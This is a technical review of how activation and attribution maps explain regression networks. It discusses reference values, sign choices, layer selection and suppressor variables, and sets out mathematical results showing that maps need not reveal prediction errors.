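The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives exact figures by adding the bidders one at a time and averaging each one's effect over all possible orders. Relative to 0, the higher bidder adds 1,100 when added first and 200 when added second, an average of 650. The lower bidder adds 900 or nothing, an average of 450. If we instead explain only the amount above 1,000, with a minimum of zero, the higher bidder adds 100 in either order and the lower bidder adds nothing. The gradient is the same in both cases, 1 for the higher bid and 0 for the lower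 one.

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most problems with more than 15 or 20 inputs. For larger networks, Letzgus and colleagues adapt layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the prediction and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the input. Changing the final constant has essentially no effect on LRP either, so they rewrite the end of the network. If the last layer computes $\hat y=b+\sum_j w_ja_j$ from activations $a_j$, they choose reference activations $\tilde a_j$ for which $\sum_j w_j\tilde a_j=\tilde y$. Then

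$$\hat y-\tilde y=b+\sum_j w_j(a_j-\tilde a_j)$$

and LRP can divide up the difference instead of the whole prediction. The output is exactly the original prediction minus the reference, and no retraining is necessary.

Many sets of reference activations satisfy this condition. To choose one, Letzgus and colleagues use a step they call flooding. They subtract the same amount $t$ from every activation, replace negative results with zero, and adjust $t$ until the weighted sum equals the reference value. Subtracting these reference activations from the originals leaves each neuron with its original activation or $t$, whichever is smaller. This removes most of the large activations, which they assume represent coarse effects, and keeps the finer effects.

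In the auction, a network can compute the higher bid as half the sum of the bids plus half their difference. If the sum neuron has the value 2,000 and the difference neuron 200, they contribute 1,000 and 100 to the price of 1,100. With a reference value of 1,000, $t$ is 100, and each neuron contributes 50 of the 100 above the reference. The share of the difference neuron, which distinguishes the bidders, rises from 9% to 50%. The other half still comes from the sum, to which both bidders contribute, so the result only approximates the Shapley answer.

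The same procedure applies to feature maps that feed into pooling and one linear unit. Suppose a network has one feature map with the values (38, 4), sum pooling and a weight of 1, so it predicts 42. Its RAM is (38, 4). For a reference value of 40, flooding gives reference activations of (37, 3) and a map of (1, 1), which attributes one of the two extra years to each position. But (38, 2) and (36, 4) also add up to 40, and they would give maps of (0, 2) and (2, 0). The prediction gives no reason to prefer any of these maps. Flooding selects (1, 1) by convention, and that map is sound only to the extent that large activations represent coarse effects.

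Letzgus and colleagues tested the method on five small datasets for which they could compute Shapley values. They scaled the squared error so that random scores with the correct total had an error of 1. Explanations from the rewritten networks had errors between 0.12 and 0.61, on average about 22% lower than those from rescaling the original explanation to the new total. The improvement was consistent but moderate, and the tests covered only reference values between zero and the prediction.

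The researchers also applied the method to a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For a 96-year-old, the map relative to age 10 was red over the whole face, meaning that every feature made the person look older than 10. Relative to age 80, the red was mainly around the eyes. For a 50-year-old, the map relative to age 40 had no strong positive or negative scores. The researchers judged these maps by eye. They also had to adjust the flooding formula for predictions below the reference.

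Their alternative is to train a second network to predict the difference from the reference value. They did this for a network that estimates the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. The individual atoms dominated the explanation when the reference value was zero, but when it was based on the average energy per atom, the chemical bonds stood out, as a chemist would expect.

But the second network is a different model, so an explanation of it may not hold for the first. On ordinary molecules, the two had nearly the same average error (0.017 and 0.015 eV). When the researchers stretched one bond of a molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 eV and the new one predicted 2.46 eV. Letzgus and colleagues warn that retraining can introduce flaws or hide existing ones.

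### Explaining the error instead of the prediction

In another approach, Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a different quantity. Hwang, Sabiu and colleagues (2023), in *The Universe is worth 64^3 pixels*, trained networks to estimate properties of the universe, such as its matter density, from simulated 3D maps of dark matter clumps. They reasoned that a higher class score means a more accurate classification, but a higher predicted density is not more accurate than a lower one, so they replaced the class score with the inverse of the prediction error. Kanda, Kawai and Nobuhara had done the same in *Visualization Method Corresponding to Regression Problems and Its Application* (2020) for a network that estimates gaze direction.

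With a prediction $\hat y$ and a true value $y$, the new target is $d=1/|\hat y-y|$. If the prediction is too high, $d=1/(\hat y-y)$, and raising the prediction makes $d$ smaller. If it is too low, $d=1/(y-\hat y)$, and raising the prediction makes $d$ larger. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial\hat y}=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{1}{(\hat y-y)^2}&\text{if }\hat y>y\\[3mm]+\dfrac{1}{(\hat y-y)^2}&\text{if }\hat y<y\end{cases}$$

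For a true age of 40, the gradient is −¼ at a prediction of 42 and +¼ at a prediction of 38. Its magnitude grows without limit as the prediction approaches the true age, and it is undefined when the two are equal.

As with other transformations of the output, this number multiplies the whole Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. The colours are then rescaled, so only its sign affects the final map. In the example with two corners, the prediction is 2. If the true value is 3, the ReLU leaves the 4 in the top left corner. If the true value is 1, all the signs flip and the ReLU leaves a 2 in the bottom right corner. Since the input, network and prediction are the same in both cases, the map shows which regions push the prediction towards the true value, not how the network arrived at that prediction.

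This method also requires the true value, which Hwang and colleagues knew because they had simulated the universes. An astronomer who applies the network to the real sky doesn't know the true value, and if they did, they wouldn't need a map to judge whether the prediction was reliable.

In practice, the researchers simplified the calculation. They gave the gradient as $-1/(\hat y-y)^2$, which is correct only for predictions that are too high. They then treated the squared error as a constant and concluded that they needed to consider only negative gradients of the prediction. This removes the true value from the calculation, so the method would work on new data, but it no longer has anything to do with accuracy. If they kept the ReLU, as their formulas suggest, the maps show regions that lower the estimate, whether it was too high or too low.

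For many of their inputs, this is the opposite of what they intended. In tests on one simulated universe, the convolutional network's estimates of matter density were off by 0.0025 on average but scattered by 0.0096, so overestimates and underestimates must both have been common. Hwang and colleagues reported that dense, relatively nearby regions influenced this estimate most. Their method supports only the narrower claim that these regions tended to lower the estimate. Regions that raised it would not appear on the map, however important they were.

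### Dividing the scale into high and low

Developers can also turn the predicted number back into classes. Al, Yun and Bae (2024), in *A Symmetric Regressor for MRI-Based Assessment of Striatal Dopamine Transporter Uptake*, trained a network to estimate a measure of dopamine cell loss in Parkinson's disease, where low values indicate more severe loss. Doctors normally obtain this measure with a radioactive tracer, but the network estimates it from magnetic resonance images of a small region of the midbrain and gives an uncertainty range for each estimate.

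The highest value in the data was 6.84. For the maps, Al and colleagues defined a "high" score as $\hat y/6.84$ and a "low" score as $1-\hat y/6.84$. They explained the high score if it was above 0.5, which corresponds to a prediction of 3.42, and the low score otherwise. They did not train a classifier, so the two gradients are exact opposites:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial g_k(i,j)}\Big(1-\frac{\hat y}{6.84}\Big)=-\frac{\partial}{\partial g_k(i,j)}\Big(\frac{\hat y}{6.84}\Big)$$

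The two classes therefore add no information and only determine the sign of the map, as the prediction error does in the cosmology study. But this rule uses the prediction instead of the true value, so it works for new patients.

The drawback is that the maps change sign abruptly at the threshold of 3.42. Two patients with predictions of 3.4 and 3.5 may have almost identical images, but one map shows what lowers the estimate and the other shows what raises it. The network's average error was 0.67, so some patients will be on the wrong side of the threshold. The threshold also depends on the highest value in the dataset. If that value had been 8, the threshold would be 4, and the map of every patient with a prediction between 3.42 and 4 would change sign.

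The maps for high predictions generally highlighted the nigrosome, a small structure that looks bright in healthy people, and parts of its surroundings. Those for low predictions mainly highlighted the neighbouring red nucleus and usually left out the nigrosome. Al and colleagues attributed this to the nigrosome losing its brightness in these patients and noted that it agrees with earlier medical research.

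The change of sign is another possible explanation. If features in the nigrosome raise the estimate, they have negative values in a map of the low score, so a map showing only positive values would omit them even where the nigrosome was still visible. Signed maps for both groups would help distinguish these explanations.

The missing nigrosome also shows why the reference value matters. As with gradient times input, a value of zero contributes nothing to a Grad-CAM or HiResCAM map. The loss of a bright spot may be the best evidence of disease, but these methods can highlight it only if some filter responds to the dark area left in its place. A comparison with a healthy reference could show the loss directly.

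Training a real classifier would not solve the problem either. Letzgus and colleagues point out that many functions cross a threshold at the same place but differ everywhere else. A classifier that separates prices above and below 1,000 may not reflect how far above 1,000 a price is, so its explanation cannot reliably account for the amount.

### The choice of layer

Late layers have coarse feature maps, and earlier layers have finer ones that respond to simpler patterns. Alishiri and Arzani (2026), in *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, show how much the choice of layer can change a single network's map. Their network takes the speed of blood in a slice through a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, and predicts the friction on the vessel wall as a grid of 36 by 36 values. To get a single number for Grad-CAM, they summed the predicted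 values. With this target, a region that shifts friction from one part of the wall to another without changing the total would receive no weight.

The maps came from four successive stages of the network, with grids of 18 by 18, 9 by 9, 4 by 4 and 2 by 2, and were all enlarged to the size of the input. The first map closely followed the sharp boundary between slow and fast blood in the lower right. The second showed more compact areas and the third broad regions. In the last map, each cell covered a quarter of the image, so only very coarse differences remained.

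Alishiri and Arzani found that the first map broadly agreed with three other methods, which also singled out the lower right quarter. This is some evidence that the map is right about that region, but the other methods compared only the four quarters of the image, so they cannot confirm the fine detail. Two of them also measured something different, the change in the network's error when the researchers blanked out parts of the input.

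The last map could also be incomplete because the network is a U-Net, which has connections that carry information from early stages directly to the output side. A map of the deepest stage leaves out what these connections carry. In any network, a developer who tries several layers and publishes the map that best fits expectations makes the agreement look stronger than it is.

Some methods combine layers instead of choosing one. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* uses LayerCAM to merge maps from all five convolutional layers of its brain-age network. LayerCAM works like HiResCAM but first sets negative gradients to zero, so the maps omit features whose increase would lower the predicted age, even for people whose brains look young.

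Before merging, the method rescales each map $M$ from the first four layers to

$$\tanh\Big(\frac{2M}{\max M}\Big)$$

which brightens weaker areas. A value at half the maximum ends up at 79% of the new maximum. The researchers took the factor 2 from earlier work that had found it best for locating objects in photographs, which is a different aim from showing how a network estimates age. They then added the four rescaled maps to the map from the last layer and normalised the total.

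In the published formula, the last map enters this sum without rescaling, so the result depends on the unit of the target. If the network predicted age in months instead of years, all the gradients would be 12 times as large. Rescaling cancels this factor in the first four maps but not in the last, which would count for 12 times as much. The highlighted regions could change even though the predicted ages were the same.

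LayerCAM was preferred to Grad-CAM in the study because of its finer resolution, illustrated with maps of one person's brain. The finer map may be easier to relate to anatomy, but the comparison did not test which method better reflected the network's calculation.

### What a paper needs to report

Readers can interpret an activation map for regression only if the paper states the following:

- **Target:** which output the map explains, in what unit, whether the gradient comes before or after a final step such as a sigmoid, and how the developer combined several outputs.
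- **Sign:** whether the map keeps negative values, and whether any ReLU or absolute value applies to the gradients or to the finished map.
- **Reference:** the reference value and how the method uses it, or a statement that there is none.
- **True values:** whether the calculation or the choice of sign requires the correct answer.
- **Method and layer:** the exact formula, the layer, the size of its grid before enlargement, and the rule for merging layers.
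- **Display:** whether all images share one colour scale, where zero lies on it, and whether the map shows one input or an average over many.

It can be unclear which method produced a map. Al and colleagues write that they used HiResCAM, but they label their example maps Grad-CAM in the caption. Their network gives each position its own weight, so the two methods can produce different maps.

A sufficient caption might read, "Signed HiResCAM map of one patient's predicted age in years, last convolutional layer (7 by 7), no reference value, colour scale from −5 to +5 years for all patients."

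## What the mathematics says about noise and highlighted inputs

Even with a complete caption, a map does not show whether the prediction is reliable. Two examples, small enough to solve by hand, show how little reliability can depend on where the highlighting falls. The prediction is perfect in the first example even though half of the highlighting lies on pure noise, and poor in the second even though all of the highlighting lies on the signal.

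### A perfect prediction that relies on noise

Suppose a network estimates a quantity $y$ from two pixels. One pixel lies in the gap of a planet-forming disk and records the signal plus stray light $n$ in the telescope. The other lies in empty sky and records only the stray light:

$$x_1=y+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

All values are deviations from the average. The signal has a variance of 1 and the stray light an independent variance of 4, so noise outweighs signal in the gap pixel. If the network predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, its error is

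$$w_1(y+n)+w_2n-y=(w_1-1)\,y+(w_1+w_2)\,n$$

and the average squared error is

$$(w_1-1)^2+4(w_1+w_2)^2$$

This is zero only for $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$. The best predictor is therefore $x_1-x_2$, which equals $y$. With a signal of 1 and stray light of 2, the pixels are 3 and 2, and the prediction is 1.

The gradient of this predictor is $(1,-1)$. A saliency map plots the absolute value of each component, so both pixels get a value of 1, although the sky pixel on its own contains no information about $y$. A reader who expected only the gap to be highlighted would distrust a prediction that has no error.

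The sky pixel is a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that a model uses to cancel noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model needs the patient's age to interpret the reading. In photographs, lighting, weather or an object in front of the subject could be suppressors.

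An activation map can hide a suppressor if it discards negative values. Suppose one feature map picks up the gap pixel and another the sky pixel, and the network adds them with weights 1 and −1. If the gap pixel is 3 and the sky pixel is 2, the RAM is $(3,-2)$. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets the −2 to zero, so the sky pixel looks irrelevant even though the network subtracts it.

Suppose instead that stray light darkens the gap pixel, so that $x_1=y-n$. The best predictor is then $x_1+x_2$. With a signal of 3 and stray light of 2, the pixels are 1 and 2, and the RAM is $(1,2)$. The ReLU keeps both values, so the empty sky looks twice as important as the gap. In both versions, the sky pixel cancels the stray light and the prediction is exact.

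### Which methods give weight to suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common explanation methods do in a slightly more general case. Theirs is a classification problem with two inputs. The class $z$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

$$x_1=z+\eta_1,\qquad x_2=\eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are Gaussian, meaning that they follow bell curves, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. Only $x_1$ depends on the class. The best classifier bases its decision on

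$$x_1-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

because $(c\,s_1/s_2)\,x_2$ is the best estimate of $\eta_1$ that $x_2$ allows. Whenever the noise terms are correlated, the suppressor has a non-zero weight.

The suppressor's weight can be large. In one of their settings ($c=0.8$, $s_1^2=0.8$, $s_2^2=0.5$), the two inputs have almost equal weights, and the subtraction reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29. In another, the suppressor's weight is just over twice that of the informative input, so a reader can't screen out suppressors by keeping only the highest-scoring inputs. The ratio of the weights is the same for a Gaussian target, so this part of the result carries over to regression.

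Wilming and colleagues then derived each method's scores for the best classifier:

| Method | What it measures | Does the suppressor get weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per small change in the input | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged along a path from a reference input | Yes, unless $x_2$ equals its reference |
| LIME | Weights of a simple model fitted to the outputs near this input | Yes |
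| SHAP | Shapley values of the model's output | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change in the inputs that flips the decision | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output as one input varies and the others keep their usual spread | Yes |
| Pixel flipping, permutation importance | Rise in error after removing or shuffling the input | Yes |
| Linear activation pattern | Covariance between the input and the output | No |
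| M-plot, FIRM | Average output among cases that share a value of the input, or how much this average varies | No |
| PatternAttribution | The model's weight times the strength of the signal in that input | No |
| Shapley values of $R^2$, the share of variance explained | Each input's part in the model's accuracy | No with one full model, yes with a new model for each set of inputs |

The methods that give the suppressor no weight all use statistics of the training data as well as the model. The linear activation pattern, which despite its name is not an activation map, shows how this works. The covariance between $x_2$ and the classifier's weighted sum is

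$$c\,s_1s_2-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2=0$$

The model subtracts exactly enough of $x_2$ to remove the shared noise, so its output no longer varies with $x_2$ across the data.

Using data statistics is not enough, however, since one version of SHAP accounts for correlations between inputs and still gives the suppressor weight. A simple model doesn't avoid the problem either, because the classifier here is already linear. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to models that add up a separate curve for each input.

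Wilming and colleagues did not analyse Grad-CAM or other activation maps. The calculation with the gap and sky pixels suggests that signed maps have the same problem, but that maps with a ReLU have it only for some directions of the noise.

### The dispute over whether this is an error

Haufe and colleagues consider it a failure when a method gives weight to suppressors. They propose that methods should at least satisfy the statistical association property, which requires any input marked as important to be statistically associated with the target. In their view, people assume this property whenever they use explanations to check a model, discover new relationships or decide what to change in the world. For instance, a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis based on tissue that looks cancerous, and might dismiss a model whose map highlights tissue unrelated to cancer, which would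 be a mistake if that tissue were a suppressor.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) call such scores false positives in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the model linearly around one input, then uses the data to correct the approximation's weights.

The sign of a score can also be misleading. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Each gram of carbohydrate raises the reading by 0.4 on average, and diabetes raises it by 40. Under the probabilities in the example, a reading of 133 implies a 47% chance of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only about 0.1% after 100 grams, because the larger breakfast already explains the high reading. Shapley values therefore associate carbohydrates with a lower risk of diabetes, which a reader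 could mistake for a protective effect.

The reply to these criticisms is that the map describes the model correctly. *AttributionLab* (2023), a test environment for explanation methods, judges an explanation by whether it identifies the features the network uses. By that standard, a map of $x_1-x_2$ that left out $x_2$ would be wrong. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) gives a formal argument that, for differentiable classifiers, any method whose scores have the right sign for each input's effect on the model must agree in sign with the gradient. In the example with two pixels, raising $x_2$ lowers the output, so a faithful score for $x_2$ must be negative rather than zero.

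Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor, since the model's output can be independent of the noise. The answer depends on whether the sky pixel changes alone or because the stray light changed. If someone edits only the sky pixel, from 2 to 3, the prediction falls from 1 to 0. If the stray light rises from 2 to 3, both pixels brighten and the prediction stays at 1. The gradient correctly describes the effect of the edit, and the linear activation pattern correctly describes how the output varies with stray light.

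Deletion tests, like the gradient, measure how much the model depends on a pixel. Setting the sky pixel to zero while keeping the weights raises the average squared error from 0 to 4, so a deletion test would confirm that the model relies on it. Haufe and colleagues object that these tests reward methods for highlighting suppressors. That objection is fair if the aim is to locate the signal, but the test correctly identifies which pixels the model uses.

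In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of Shapley values and argue that the right choice between them depends on the purpose. The interventional version varies the unknown inputs independently of the known ones, while the observational version gives the unknown inputs values that usually occur with the known ones.

In a model of loan defaults, setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average lowered the predicted risk much faster with the interventional ranking, which reflects what the model computes, than with the observational ranking. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational ranking found more of those 40 genes. But it also assigned importance to body mass index in a mortality model that did not have this input.

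Neither version gives the suppressor a score of zero. When the gap pixel is 3 and the sky pixel is 2, their interventional scores are 3 and −2. In the observational version, the gap pixel alone gives a prediction of 0.6, the sky pixel alone gives 0, and both together give 1. Averaging each pixel's contribution over the two orders gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The sky pixel's score changes sign between the versions, although the model, the input and the perfect prediction are the same.

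The statistical association property also has a weakness, which Martin and Haufe acknowledge. It is defined for one input at a time, but some inputs are informative only in combination. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each −1 or 1 at random and the target is their product, $y=x_1x_2$. (Martin and Haufe use values of 0 and 1, for which the example fails.) The two inputs together determine the target, but neither is associated with it alone, so a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero.

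The same data could also come from a different causal structure. Since $x_2^2=1$, the equation $y=x_1x_2$ is equivalent to $x_1=yx_2$. The target could therefore be an independent signal whose sign the noise $x_2$ flips at random, which would make $x_2$ a suppressor. Both explanations produce the same data and the same best predictor, so no calculation from the data and the model can determine whether $x_2$ is a cause of the target or noise. This supports Martin and Haufe's conclusion that separating the two requires causal knowledge. Their version of Shapley values uses such knowledge and gives breakfast a score of zero.

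The two sides are arguing about different steps in the inference from a map to a reliable prediction. If the map is meant to show what the model uses, as the faithfulness argument assumes, then weight on a suppressor is correct because the model uses it. The critics are right that a faithful highlight cannot establish that the model is using the signal. Weight on a suppressor is an error only if someone presents the map as showing where the signal is. Neither argument shows whether the model is accurate on a particular input.

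Removing suppressors from the map can make it less useful for judging reliability. Suppose astronomers move the network to a telescope in which stray light reaches the two pixels independently, still with a variance of 4 each. The error is now the difference between two unrelated noise terms and has a variance of 8, compared with 1 for always guessing the average. The gradient is $(1,-1)$ at both telescopes, so it doesn't reveal the failure, but it shows that the predictions depend on the sky pixel. A linear activation pattern calculated from the old data would highlight only the gap, making the network look reliable.

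### A poor prediction from the right pixel

If the sky pixel is missing altogether, the network has only the gap pixel:

$$x=y+e$$

The signal $y$ again has a variance of 1 and the independent noise $e$ a variance of 4, so the SNR is ¼. For a prediction of $wx$, the error is

$$wx-y=(w-1)\,y+we$$

and the average squared error is

$$(w-1)^2+4w^2=5w^2-2w+1$$

Setting the derivative, $10w-2$, to zero gives $w=0.2$. The average squared error is then $0.64+0.16=0.8$.

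Always predicting the average would give an error of 1, so the network explains only a fifth of the variance. If $y$ were an age with a standard deviation of 10 years, the typical error would be 8.9 years. For Gaussian signal and noise, no predictor, however complex, does better.

The map nevertheless looks perfect. If the image has 99 more pixels containing only independent noise, the best weight for each is zero, because these pixels help neither to estimate the signal nor to cancel the noise. All the highlighting therefore falls on the one pixel that carries the signal. The map is faithful and the model uses the right pixel, but the prediction is poor because that pixel provides only weak evidence.

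More generally, for a noise variance of $v$, the best weight is $1/(1+v)$ and the remaining error variance is $v/(1+v)$:

| Noise variance | Best weight | Remaining error variance | Map after rescaling to a maximum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 on the signal pixel, 0 elsewhere |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 on the signal pixel, 0 elsewhere |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 on the signal pixel, 0 elsewhere |
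| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 on the signal pixel, 0 elsewhere |

The usual rescaling makes the saliency maps identical, although the predictions range from good to nearly worthless.

### When no map can reveal the error

Each row of that table describes a different dataset with its own best predictor. A user more often wants to compare inputs to the same network and keep the predictions with convincing maps. Under certain conditions, no kind of map can make this work.

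Suppose the inputs and the target are jointly Gaussian, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. The best predictor is then linear, and the argument has three steps:

1. The error $\varepsilon=y-\hat y$ is uncorrelated with every input. Otherwise, adding a small multiple of that input to the prediction would improve it. In the example with one pixel, the covariance between $y-0.2x$ and $x$ is $1-0.2\times5=0$.
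2. For jointly Gaussian quantities, being uncorrelated implies being independent. The error is a weighted sum of the target and the inputs, so it is independent of the whole input.
3. A map is a calculation from the input and the fixed model. Anything calculated from the input is also independent of the error.

Stanford University's *MMSE estimation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the corresponding formula. With $\Sigma_{yx}$ for the covariances between target and inputs and $\Sigma_x$ for those among the inputs, the expected squared error for a given input is

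$$\mathrm{Var}(y)-\Sigma_{yx}\,\Sigma_x^{-1}\,\Sigma_{xy}$$

The input's actual values do not appear in it. The slides call this "a special property of Gaussians".

The half of the predictions with the best-looking maps would therefore have the same average error as the other half. This holds for saliency maps, Grad-CAM, maps with a reference value and any future method. It also holds for a score that a second network calculates from the map.

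The result depends on the following assumptions:

- The error of the best predictor is independent of the input. Joint Gaussianity guarantees this but is not necessary. If $y=g(x)+e$ for any function $g$, with $e$ independent of $x$ and zero on average, the same conclusion holds for a network that computes $g$. Such a network can be highly nonlinear, with a different map for every input.
- The network is the best predictor. Suppose it uses a weight of 0.5 on the single pixel instead of 0.2. Its expected squared error is then $0.8+0.09x^2$, which is 0.8 at $x=0$ but 2.24 at $x=4$. Gradient times input is $0.5x$, so a large value on this map would correctly warn of a larger error.
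- New inputs come from the same distribution as the data for which the predictor is best. At the new telescope, for example, $x_1-x_2$ is no longer the best predictor.
- The map uses no information about the true value beyond the input and the model. Random noise, as in SmoothGrad, makes no difference if it is independent of the error. Maps based on the prediction error, as in the cosmology study by Hwang and colleagues, violate this condition.

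The result shows that maps can be linked to errors only if at least one of these assumptions is violated. Correctly highlighting the signal does not create such a link. Real networks rarely meet all of the assumptions exactly, so maps could still be useful for finding errors.

### When the expected error depends on the input

A target that is not Gaussian can create a link, but sometimes in the opposite direction from the one readers expect. Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021), in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, consider a target that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The input is $x=y+e$, where the Gaussian noise $e$ has a variance of $\sigma^2$. The best prediction is

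$$\hat y=\tanh\Big(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

With a noise variance of 1, an input of 0 gives a prediction of 0. The true value is equally likely to be −1 or 1, so the expected squared error is 1. An input of 2 gives a prediction of 0.96 and an expected squared error of 0.07. The gradients at these two inputs are also 1 and 0.07, so a saliency map on a fixed scale would be brightest for the least reliable prediction.

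This follows from a general identity, which Dytso and colleagues trace to earlier work by Hatsell and Nolte. For an input that is the target plus independent Gaussian noise, the best predictor satisfies

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial x}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)$ is the expected squared error for that input. The example with one Gaussian pixel obeys it too, since $0.8/4=0.2$, but there both sides are the same for every input.

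Dytso and colleagues prove a version that also covers images. Suppose the network sees a clean image with pixels $s_i$ plus Gaussian noise that is independent between pixels, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. If the noise tells nothing further about the target, the gradient of the best prediction is

$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,y\mid x)}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The covariance describes how strongly the pixel's clean value and the target still vary together once the noisy image is known. A pixel therefore has a large gradient if knowing its clean value better would still change the estimate substantially. If the noisy image already determines the target well, the gradient can be small even at the pixels that provide the decisive evidence. If the noise is correlated between pixels, the formula mixes their covariances, and a pixel without any signal can have a nonzero gradient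 because it acts as a suppressor, helping to cancel the noise in other pixels.

These identities are exact only for the best predictor. *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) reports that the gradients of networks trained to remove noise from images deviate from the ideal ones. Users also can't get the error directly from a saliency map if they don't know the noise variance or if the software has rescaled the map.

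When the noise level varies visibly between images, brighter highlights go with more reliable predictions, as readers expect. Suppose the noise variance in the gap pixel is 0.25 in half of the images and 4 in the other half, and grain in the empty sky shows which kind an image is. The best predictor uses the grain to set its weight, multiplying the gap pixel by 0.8 in the cleaner images, where the error variance is 0.2, and by 0.2 in the noisier ones, where the error variance is 0.8. On a common colour scale, the gap is brighter when the prediction is more reliable, because the noise level affects both the map and the error.

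Rescaling each map to its own maximum removes this difference in the gap's brightness. Even on a common scale, the brightness adds no information about the error beyond what a user could get by measuring the grain. Within each group of images, the data are still jointly Gaussian for a known noise level, so no map can separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

The link also requires that the network has learned to adjust its weight to the grain. A network that ignores the grain must use one weight for all images, and the best single weight is 0.32. Its error variance is about 0.49 for clean images and 0.87 for noisy ones, but its gradient at the gap is the same for both.

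## Experiments in which the noise is known

The calculations above describe ideal predictors, and a trained network is at best close to one. To test trained networks, researchers can generate their own data, choosing which inputs carry the signal and how much noise to add. They can then measure how much of a map falls on noise.

### Signal among irrelevant inputs

The regression tests in *ChaosMining* (2024) use 15 mathematical formulas, each of which computes a target from one to ten inputs. The standard setup adds 100 irrelevant inputs drawn from the same distribution. A small fully connected network then learns to predict the target from 8,000 examples and is tested on another 2,000.

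The benchmark uses the term "low SNR" for this, in an unusual sense. Informative inputs are rare, but they are clean because the noise is in separate inputs. A network that ignores the irrelevant inputs can therefore predict almost perfectly. That is impossible for the single gap pixel with an SNR of ¼, where signal and noise are combined in the same pixel.

The benchmark compares the plain gradient with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (a faster relative of integrated gradients) and feature ablation, which sets an input to zero and measures how much the output changes. If a formula has five informative inputs, a method's score is the fraction of those five that it ranks in its top five. The plain gradient consistently scored best.

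A likely reason is that the other methods depend on an input's value as well as on the network's sensitivity to it. Suppose a network has a weight of 1 for an informative input and, because training is imperfect, a weight of 0.05 for an irrelevant one. The gradients, which measure sensitivity, are 1 and 0.05, so they rank the inputs correctly. Gradient times input measures each input's contribution to the output. If the inputs' values are 0.02 and 0.8, the contributions are 0.02 and 0.04, and the irrelevant input ranks higher.

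The ranking of the methods changed when they were scored by how closely their values matched those calculated from the formula. Integrated gradients came first, followed by feature ablation and the plain gradient.

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, found an even larger difference in a regression benchmark for contributions. They simulated a million maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each and computed a climate variable from each map by adding up a separate function of the temperature at each point, so they knew each point's true contribution relative to zero. The target had no noise, and their network explained 99% of its variance. On average, the plain gradient had almost no correlation with the true contributions, while gradient times input and integrated gradients had correlations of about 0.8.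 A gradient map can therefore be good at finding the inputs that matter and still contain almost no information about what each input contributed to a particular prediction.

In both benchmarks, more accurate models had more accurate maps. In *ChaosMining*, the scores of all four methods rose and fell with the network's accuracy. Mamalakis and colleagues also explained a linear model, which captured only 65% of the variance, and its maps had an average correlation of 0.55 with the true contributions. These results support a link between reliability and map quality, but only across models and when the true map is known. They don't show that a good-looking map identifies the more accurate predictions of a single network.

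The image tests in *ChaosMining* are classification tasks. Each image contains a small photograph, which the network has to classify, on a background of either random noise or a picture of flowers. The photograph fills about 2% of the image. Most methods located it much better against flowers than against random noise. The plain gradient did only slightly better against flowers, but it was still the best method in most conditions. Feature ablation beat it when the photograph was always in the centre of a flower picture, but this test may have favoured ablation, which removed one of 49 square patches at a time. If these patches tile the image, the central one coincides exactly with the photograph.

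The audio tests were also classification tasks. Each input had a spoken command in one of ten channels and noise or animal sounds in the other nine. Here too, networks and maps did better with structured backgrounds than with random noise. Integrated gradients did worst for every type of network.

### How much of the map falls on noise

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, measured directly what share of the attribution goes to irrelevant inputs. The task is to sort rows of a table with 20 columns into three classes. Only the first five columns matter, or six in one version, and the rest are noise. If a method spread its scores evenly, 75% would fall on noise, or 70% in the version with six informative columns. The model was a fully connected network, and the results are averages over four runs:

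| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 30% | 46% | 54% |

All the methods did better than an even spread, but in the task with interactions, four of the five still assigned about half or more of their scores to noise. The network classified 84% of the test rows correctly in that task.

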